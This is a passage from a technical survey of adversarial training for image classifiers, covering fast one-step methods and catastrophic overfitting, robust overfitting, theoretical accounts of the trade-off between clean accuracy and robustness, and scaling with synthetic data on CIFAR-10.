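Nearly all the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the attack steps, so researchers looked for ways to use only one. Free training, introduced in 2019, uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the image and the weights. It repeats each batch m times and updates both the attack and the weights each time. With m = 8 and an eighth as many passes over the data, the total computation is close to that of ordinary training.

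*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM and changed little except the starting point. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, takes one step of size 1.25ε, and clips the resulting perturbation to the budget. In the paper's tests, models trained this way were about as robust as PGD-trained models, and one pass over the data took as much computation as two passes of ordinary training.

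One-step training can fail badly, however. In the 2017 results, the network trained on FGSM attacks correctly classified 95.1% of images under FGSM but none under PGD. It even did better on FGSM-attacked images than on unaltered ones, a sign that it had learned to use the attack as a clue to the label. Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to withstand only the attack used in training.

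Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. In logs with one entry per pass over the data, the collapse appears as a sudden drop from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass. The training loss does not show it. Accuracy against a three-step attack was also misleading, rising to 86% during the collapse. A developer who uses one-step training therefore needs to test regularly with an attack of ten or more steps.

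### What causes the collapse

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear between the original image and the end of the step. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that after a collapse, a network trained at 8/255 did well against steps of 6/255 but badly against steps of 2/255. It had learned to classify inputs correctly near where the training attack always lands, but the worst inputs now lay partway there. The researchers call this epsilon overfitting.

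*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern instead of the image's content.

Pan asked why training doesn't repair the damage. He moved step by step from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, and measured the one-step training loss along the way. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. With the loss nearly flat in that direction, its gradient barely pushed the weights back. This fits well with epsilon overfitting. If the attack lands only where the network has learned to be right, the loss will hardly reflect the network's failures elsewhere.

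Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, concluded that a random start helps because it shortens the average change, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. They did not find variety among the attacks to be the crucial factor. Teymourian and colleagues put more weight on variety, but their own ablation, in which they removed one component of their method at a time, supports the step-length explanation. Removing the randomly varied step sizes lowered accuracy under a 10-step attack only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the rule that sets the step length lowered it to 17.23%. They ran the ablation on only one dataset.

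### Preventing it

A random start is not enough when the perturbation budget is large. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy of 22.24% for one-step training with a random start and 30.65% for PGD training. They added a penalty, GradAlign, for gradients that point in different directions at nearby inputs. N-FGSM instead starts from stronger noise and omits the final clipping. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, start each attack from perturbations that succeeded earlier in training.

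SORA adjusts the step length during training. Each one-step update computes a gradient before the attack step to choose its direction, and can provide a second one after the step with almost no extra computation. If the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point the same way. In one run, their agreement began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy against FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy against PGD.

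SORA keeps a running value v for how much of the original slope remains after the step, and sets the next maximum step to 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε. With ε = 8/255, the maximum step is 16/255 (the cap) at v = 0.9, about 10/255 at v = 0.5, and about 5/255 at v = 0. SORA then picks a random step between zero and this maximum for each colour value.

Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest step almost throughout training. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, it shortened the step repeatedly and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. For the earlier methods, a search for better settings found either none that worked on PathMNIST or only ones that did badly on other datasets.

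Pan lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. He keeps a running average of the weights and checks accuracy under a 10-step attack after every pass. If accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best, he resets the weights to the average, which collapses later or not at all. In one run, final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points, but 7.94% with a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset one pass later. The reset fails with plain FGSM training because the average drifts too, so Pan combined it with a stronger one-step method.

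*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast methods on identical networks and schedules, without extra data. Pan added his own results to the comparison. Some of the AutoAttack scores at ε = 8/255 are below. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
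| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Free training | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here only because the benchmark keeps the best version of each network, and when a run collapses, that version comes from before the collapse. Several fast methods beat plain PGD training, but averaging the weights adds about 6 points to PGD on CIFAR-10, so PGD with weight averaging is the stronger baseline. Pan's method matches that baseline in about half the time, 1.05 hours against roughly 2. The evidence that his method prevents collapse is weaker, because he had only four runs on CIFAR-10. None collapsed, but by his own calculation that result is compatible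 with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

### Robust overfitting and when to stop

PGD training has a different failure mode, which Rice, Wong and Kolter documented in 2020 and called robust overfitting. The network fits the attacked versions of its training pictures too closely, so robust accuracy on those pictures keeps rising while robust accuracy on new pictures peaks and then declines. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it develops over many passes through the training data, and it occurs even when the training attack is strong.

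The simplest remedy is early stopping: keeping the version of the network that did best under attack on pictures held out from training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this in 2014, when they noticed that error on unaltered held-out digits had levelled off while error on attacked ones was still changing. Rice and her co-authors found that early stopping alone made plain PGD training about as good as nearly all the newer methods of the time, including TRADES. A comparison that stops one method at its peak and runs another to the end can therefore make a gain from early stopping look like a gain from a better algorithm.

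Pan's procedure is typical. He sets aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, attacks them with ten steps of PGD after every pass, and keeps the highest-scoring of 100 versions. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, each measurement has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest of 100 such scores tends to overstate robustness, so the final figure has to come from separate test images, and it should come from a stronger attack. One of Pan's runs without resets still scored high against PGD on the held-out images after it had lost its robustness on the test set.

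Other remedies change how the weights move. Averaging them over time smooths out fluctuations late in training. In adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, the program first attacks the pictures and then nudges the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient at the nudged weights and applies the update to the original ones. This favours weights for which nearby values also give a low loss under attack, and networks with such weights tend to do better on new pictures. Dabouei et al. (2022) report in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* that a different rule for combining gradients within a batch also eases robust overfitting and makes training less sensitive to its settings.

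Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to the objective. In the min-max form, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. But the attacker's aim is a wrong label, and a higher loss doesn't always lead to one. Raising the loss on an image from 0.1 to 0.6 leaves its predicted label unchanged, while raising it from 0.6 to 1.2 may change it. They therefore propose giving the attacker and defender different objectives.

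## What robustness costs in accuracy, and why

An adversarially trained classifier usually labels fewer unaltered pictures correctly than an ordinarily trained one. Papers on robust models seldom report the size of this gap, because they compare each new model with earlier robust ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added the missing ordinarily trained baselines for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in accuracy on unaltered pictures (clean accuracy), in percentage points. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

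| Dataset and budget | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against the same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

### Which baseline to use

The best ordinary model is a poor baseline for judging a training method, because it usually has a different architecture (arrangement of layers) as well. Comparing networks with the same architecture removes that difference. Bunzel could match 184 models, but for 94 of them there was no published accuracy for the exact architecture, so he used a related network as a proxy.

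The proxies seem to have inflated the CIFAR-100 figure. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a reported gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the proxy network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A similar ordinary network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap about 6 points. The average of 14.0 from exact matches is more reliable than 17.5, though it comes from only ten models.

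Exact matches leave some uncertainty too. For one popular CIFAR-10 network, Bunzel uses a published accuracy of 96.0%, while RobustBench lists 94.78% for its own ordinarily trained copy. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra data, which can hide part of the accuracy loss. The averages also include models from as early as 2018. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than the site's ordinary network, although it is larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

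In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues avoided most of these problems by training the same network with and without PGD training. PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 95.9% to 91.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed at about 99%. The drop in accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task, and it has been small for some models that score text.

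Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many inputs are attacks. In the CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues, the hardened network was 10.3 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean inputs, but scored 43.5% under attack, where the ordinary one scored 0.0%. If attacks make up a share q of all inputs and every error is equally bad, the hardened network makes fewer errors when 43.5q > 10.3(1 − q), or when q is above about 19%. For the top RobustBench entry, which loses 1.1 points of clean accuracy and scores 73.7% under attack, the threshold is about 1.5%. An evaluator that a policy trains against could well face a higher share of attacks than that.

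### A task where the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

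Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy benefits from relying on the weak features, because together they predict the label more accurately than the strong feature does.

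An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. On an example labelled +1, this moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the averaging classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift turns a strong feature of 1 into 0.94, which has the same sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

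The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the budget is at least 2η, then a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

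The limit exists because the attacker can make an example of one class look like an unattacked example of the other. Suppose the label is +1, the strong feature is right, and the attacker has reversed the weak features. This example looks the same as an unattacked one with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same label, so it misclassifies the unattacked example whenever it classifies the attacked one correctly. The attacked case is 19 times as common (95% against 5%), so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

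More data doesn't help, because even a classifier with full knowledge of the task faces the same limit. Adversarial training still changes which features a classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features have a slightly higher mean of 0.04, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Training on attacked inputs gives 95% for both.

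### Fragile features in real pictures

Real pictures may also contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call these non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They ran two experiments to test whether networks use them.

In one experiment, researchers picked a random new label for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They then altered the picture slightly, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, until an ordinarily trained network gave it that label, and saved it with the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

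The small changes might have added faint traces of robust features, such as a hint of a cat's ears. To rule this out, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed rule that gave every picture the label of the next class on the list. The visible content now consistently matched a wrong label, so a network that learned from it would do worse than guessing on the ordinary test set. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy, which is strong evidence that the changes contained patterns that help to classify new pictures.

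In the other experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they took a different, randomly chosen picture and altered it until it produced nearly the same activity as the training picture in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The altered picture should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

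| Training pictures | Training | Clean | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when only the data was changed, so vulnerability depends on the content of the images as well as the training method. The experiment gives weaker evidence about the cost in accuracy. Clean accuracy fell by 10 points when the images were rebuilt from the robust network's features, but it also fell by nearly 8 points in the control, so most of the loss may come from rebuilding the images.

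Non-robust features can also exist without forcing a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one with perfect accuracy and robustness.

### Do real images force a trade-off?

Tsipras and colleagues built a task in which the two classes overlap, but Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes do not. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one of a different class. The smallest was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031.

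If classes are this far apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is both accurate and robust. An attacked picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so the attack cannot change its label.

This proof needs the distance to every possible picture of each class, but Yang and colleagues could measure only the pictures in the dataset. Samples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the theorem rules out a classifier for that task that is both highly accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features, any two sampled examples almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the attacker's 0.06. The measured separation is therefore weak evidence that real images are free of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge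 that it does not imply perfect accuracy on all possible pictures.

They attribute the loss seen in practice to training methods that generalise poorly. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its unaltered training images but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, the gap in accuracy between training and test images was 50 points. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under a 10-step attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of PGD training by less than 2 points, so most of the 10-point loss remained.

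#### Too little data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that a robust and accurate classifier must exist, because people classify images accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes. They suggest that training fails to find one because data are limited, and they showed that adding correct examples to a small training set can make a model worse.

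Adding a correctly labeled training example can increase a linear model's average error. Suppose the true weights on three inputs are (1, 0, 2), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the value 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training procedure picks the smallest, (0, 0, 2). Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The estimate of the first weight has improved, but the second is now wrong. If the second input has a variance of 10 and the first a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

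Adversarial training also adds correctly labeled examples, because an attacked picture keeps its label, and these can distort what a model learns elsewhere in the same way. The distortion disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they enlarged the training set. But Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found, mainly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples and began to hurt it only as they added more. Both findings could be true if the accuracy loss first appears and later shrinks as the training set grows, but neither study establishes this.

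Adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs even with unlimited data. Kumano (2026) found this in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, which studied classes that form overlapping bell-shaped clusters. In that setting, the most robust classifier gives less weight to features that vary little, because a small change can make them misleading even though they are useful on unaltered inputs.

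#### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, also assumes that robust and accurate classifiers exist, but suggests that they are more complex than the ones developers train. In his first example, each of n inputs equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With n = 100,000, the sum of the inputs averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign almost always matches the label.

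If a linear classifier adds up 100,000 inputs, an attacker who may shift each one by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier avoids this weakness. A slightly more complex classifier rounds each input to +1 or −1 before adding, which undoes the attack without reducing clean accuracy.

Rounding is easy, but a robust classifier can be far more complex than an ordinary one. In the second example, one faint input reveals the answer, and the other inputs determine it only through a long calculation. An ordinary classifier reads the faint input, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to do the calculation, which takes exponentially longer.

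Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that overly simple models explain the loss of accuracy in practice, because large networks are flexible enough to memorise even random labels. But a network that can represent a complex function may still not learn it. Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks were more accurate on both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, which fits Nakkiran's view but doesn't prove it.

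#### How far the boundary has to move

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the classifier that is most accurate on unaltered inputs with the one that makes the fewest errors under attack, allowing the boundary between two classes to take any shape. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance between the two classifiers' boundaries is at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the attack budget. If the boundary of the classifier most accurate on unaltered inputs is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times ε.

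A small shift in the boundary can still greatly reduce accuracy if many examples lie close to it. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, moving the averaging classifier's boundary by 0.06 would mislabel nearly all of one class. The limit in the earlier theorem applies to every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about linear classifiers. Their own result doesn't overturn that limit.

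Their guarantee for finite data also requires roughly ε^(−Cd) training examples, where d is the number of inputs and C lies between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that number has thousands of digits. The result shows that flexible classifiers need not move far from the best clean boundary, but it gives no usable estimate of how much accuracy a real image classifier would lose in exchange for robustness.

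#### What each account predicts

| Account | Suggested cause | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The best clean accuracy requires fragile features | The cost remains with unlimited data and any network |
| Yang and colleagues | Training methods generalise poorly | Better training methods can remove it |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Too few training examples | It shrinks as the training set grows |
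| Nakkiran | Classifiers are too simple | It shrinks with more complex classifiers |
| Morris and colleagues | The attack budget moves the boundary | With flexible classifiers and enough data, the shift shrinks with the budget |

The causes can operate together. Ilyas and colleagues point out that robust training discards non-robust features, which leaves less information in each picture, so a network should need more pictures to learn equally well. More data would then recover some of the lost accuracy, even if the loss originally came from discarding those features.

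Human vision is weaker evidence than it seems that a classifier can become robust without losing accuracy, because a classifier could match people and still be less accurate than it was before giving up its fragile features. Tsipras and colleagues note that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use patterns that people ignore. Existing experiments show that part of the loss of accuracy is avoidable, but none shows that all of it is.

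### Easing the trade-off

In TRADES, β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy within a single training run. Other methods are designed to improve one while losing less of the other.

Robust self-training uses unlabelled images. An ordinary network labels them, and a second network then trains to give the same labels whether or not the images are attacked. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, this improves robustness without reducing clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it beat plain adversarial training on both measures at every training-set size they tried. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains why unlabelled data can be enough. In its toy problem, an ordinary model needs only a few labels to become accurate, and can then label the many extra points that the robust model needs.

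A developer can also weaken the training attack on some pictures. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this for CIFAR-10 training pictures that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. The change hardly affected the network's final robustness, and with a suitable setting it improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining pictures badly damaged robustness. A likely reason is that the network cannot learn to withstand full-strength attacks on pictures so close to its decision boundary, and trying to learn this only distorts that boundary.

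Another approach is to average the label probabilities of a robust network and an ordinary one, giving each network a weight. Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.8 and the ordinary one 0.2. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the robust network gives 0.40 to "cat" and 0.45 to "dog", while the ordinary network gives 0.95 and 0.03. The weighted average is 0.51 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", which corrects the robust network's mistake.

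Under attack, the ordinary network may put all its probability on "dog". The mixture is still right if the robust network's lead for "cat" over "dog", multiplied by 0.8, exceeds 0.2, which requires a lead of more than 0.25. The method works well when the robust network has high confidence in its correct answers under attack and low confidence in its wrong answers on unaltered pictures.

*MixedNUTS* (2024) strengthens this pattern by reshaping the networks' scores before mixing them. It needs no further training, only a search over a few settings. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Single robust networks of comparable size on RobustBench, trained with 50 million synthetic images, score about 93.3% and 71%. Mixing gains about 2 points of clean accuracy and loses roughly 1 point of robust accuracy. An earlier method, which trained a third network to set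 the mixing weights, had almost the same clean accuracy but 68.06% robust accuracy.

The mixture has about 500 million weights, and both networks must process every input. It also needs a test that attacks both networks together, since an attack designed for only one would make the mixture look more robust than it is. On RobustBench, *MixedNUTS* had 70.08% accuracy under the standard version of AutoAttack and 69.71% under a version adapted to the mixture.

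## What more data, larger models and more compute buy

The robust network inside *MixedNUTS* was trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches about 95% accuracy without synthetic images. There is a theoretical reason to expect robustness to need so many more examples.

### Why robust learning needs more data

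In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but is hard to find from few examples. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and consists of d numbers drawn from normal distributions with means yθ and standard deviation σ. The learner doesn't know the vector θ, which has Euclidean length √d, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

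One labelled example is then enough to classify new ones with at most 1% error. A learner that averages its examples needs a constant times ε²√d of them to get the same error under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, about the same as giving every input the same label.

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The learner multiplies its one training example by that example's label and uses the result as weights. The weighted sum on new examples averages 10,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 4.1, so an attacker who shifts every number in an example by 0.5 can move the sum by about 20,000 and reverse nearly every answer. Averaging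 ten training examples reduces the average size of the weights to 1.5. The same attacker can then move the sum by only about 7,500, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time even under attack. If d grows a hundredfold and σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), robustness takes about 100 examples, while one example is still enough without an attacker.

The proof of the lower bound shows how an attacker can make the two classes look alike to the learner. After a few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of θ has small entries. If they are all below ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every +1 example and add it to every −1 example. Given what the learner knows, both classes are then centred on zero.

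How many more examples robust training needs depends on the data. If every input is exactly +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's first example, rounding removes any shift smaller than 1, and one training input is enough even under attack. MNIST is close to this case. Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer reduced the number of digits needed for robust training, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy. They concluded that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

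### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Researchers first added real photographs without labels, as in robust self-training. Later they turned to generated pictures, most successfully from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The CIFAR-10 page of RobustBench, as it stood in April 2026, records the progress under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

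| Year | Training data beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs, larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated pictures | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

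Data explains only part of the rise. The 2020 work also trained the same network without extra photographs and reached 57.14%. Better training and a larger network had therefore added 13 points since 2017, and the photographs added almost 9 more. The 2021 work used its 100 million pictures to train three networks of increasing size, which scored 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%. Picture quality matters too. The 2023 entry scored 4.6 points higher than the 2021 work with the same type of network and half as many pictures.

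The generators learned from CIFAR-10's own training pictures, so the rise from 57.14% to 73.71% required no new photographs. The limit Schmidt and colleagues proved applies to any algorithm with a given number of real examples. CIFAR-10 may have such a limit, but the networks of 2018 were far below it.

The 2024 record still ranks first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench, from 2023, scores 42.66% and also uses 50 million synthetic images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal, as well as its synthetic images, and reports higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

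### A formula for size, data and quality

The 2024 record came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, an attempt to predict how far scaling could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came in seven grades of quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower is better, and the sets ranged from 35.54 at worst to 1.65 at best.

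They fitted the loss on attacked test pictures with a sum of three terms:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The β here is an exponent and has nothing to do with the β in TRADES. The last two terms depend on picture quality:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16

For images of perfect quality, with an FID of 0, the fitted formula for the loss is L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48, where N is the size of the network and D is the number of training images. A larger network lowers the first term and more images lower the second, but neither affects the third, so the loss in this formula cannot fall below 0.48. Lower-quality images raise this minimum and also shrink the part of the loss that more images could remove.

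The small exponents make progress expensive. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many pictures. In the fitted runs, accuracy under a 40-step attack was close to 1.26 − 0.75L, which turns the formula into predictions:

- The record network has 366 million weights and saw 500 million training samples, some of them more than once. At an FID of 1.65 its three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives an accuracy of 74%. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack.
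- Ten times the weights and ten times the pictures, for a hundred times the computation, would give 78%.
- An unlimited network and unlimited pictures of the same quality would give 84%.
- With perfect pictures as well, accuracy would level off at about 90%.

The record training run took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on this test would take about 10³⁰, a billion times as many, even with unlimited perfect training images. That much computation would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

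The attack itself accounts for part of the extra compute. With ten attack steps, an update in TRADES training takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. This is slightly less than the eleven times you would get by counting each attack step as a full update and adding the update itself, mainly because an attack step needs a gradient for the image but not for the weights.

The formula can also be used to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. Weights and pictures should increase at about the same rate, and by that standard the 2023 record used too large a network and too few pictures. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with the record's 70.69%. Halving the network from the recommended size adds only about 10% to the training computation, which is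 worthwhile for a model that will run many times.

The predicted plateau is less certain than the advice on budgets. No generator had an FID near zero and no network came close to 90%, so the figure is a long extrapolation in several directions. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula, whose floor of 0.52 corresponds to about 87%. Both formulas put the limit well below 100%, but where it lies is uncertain.

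### Attacked pictures that fool people

A floor in the loss could come from the training method or from the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test pictures that their record-setting network got wrong. Three members of the team labelled each picture and marked their confidence as high or low, and GPT-4 labelled the pictures too. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

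On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The attack had blurred some objects until nobody could tell what they were, and had made others look like something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog.

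Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They called the other 727 invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong label. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the labellers' to 96.46%.

If the right yardstick is human performance of about 90%, rather than perfection, the record is 17 points short instead of 26. A network that scores above 90% may be learning something odd, because it gains points for calling a picture a horse when people see a dog. Training could have the same problem. In one example, the weaker attack used in training produced a picture that people could take for either a horse or a dog, but its label was still "horse".

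Three people's judgments are enough to show that some attacked pictures no longer fit their labels, since anyone can look at the pictures and check, but not enough to fix the ceiling at 90%. All three belonged to the team, and nobody tested the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures. They also made some errors that had nothing to do with the attack. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones, which implies that they mislabelled at least a tenth of the clean ones. The attacked pictures also came from attacks on this one network. Earlier work found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid pictures may well change as networks improve.

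Human performance isn't a mathematical limit on adversarial robustness. Given the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes, a horse image altered to look like a dog may still be much closer to the original than to any real dog image in the dataset. A network could in principle use that difference to classify it as a horse, though it's unclear whether that would be desirable.

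### Slow gains on CIFAR-10, faster ones on ImageNet

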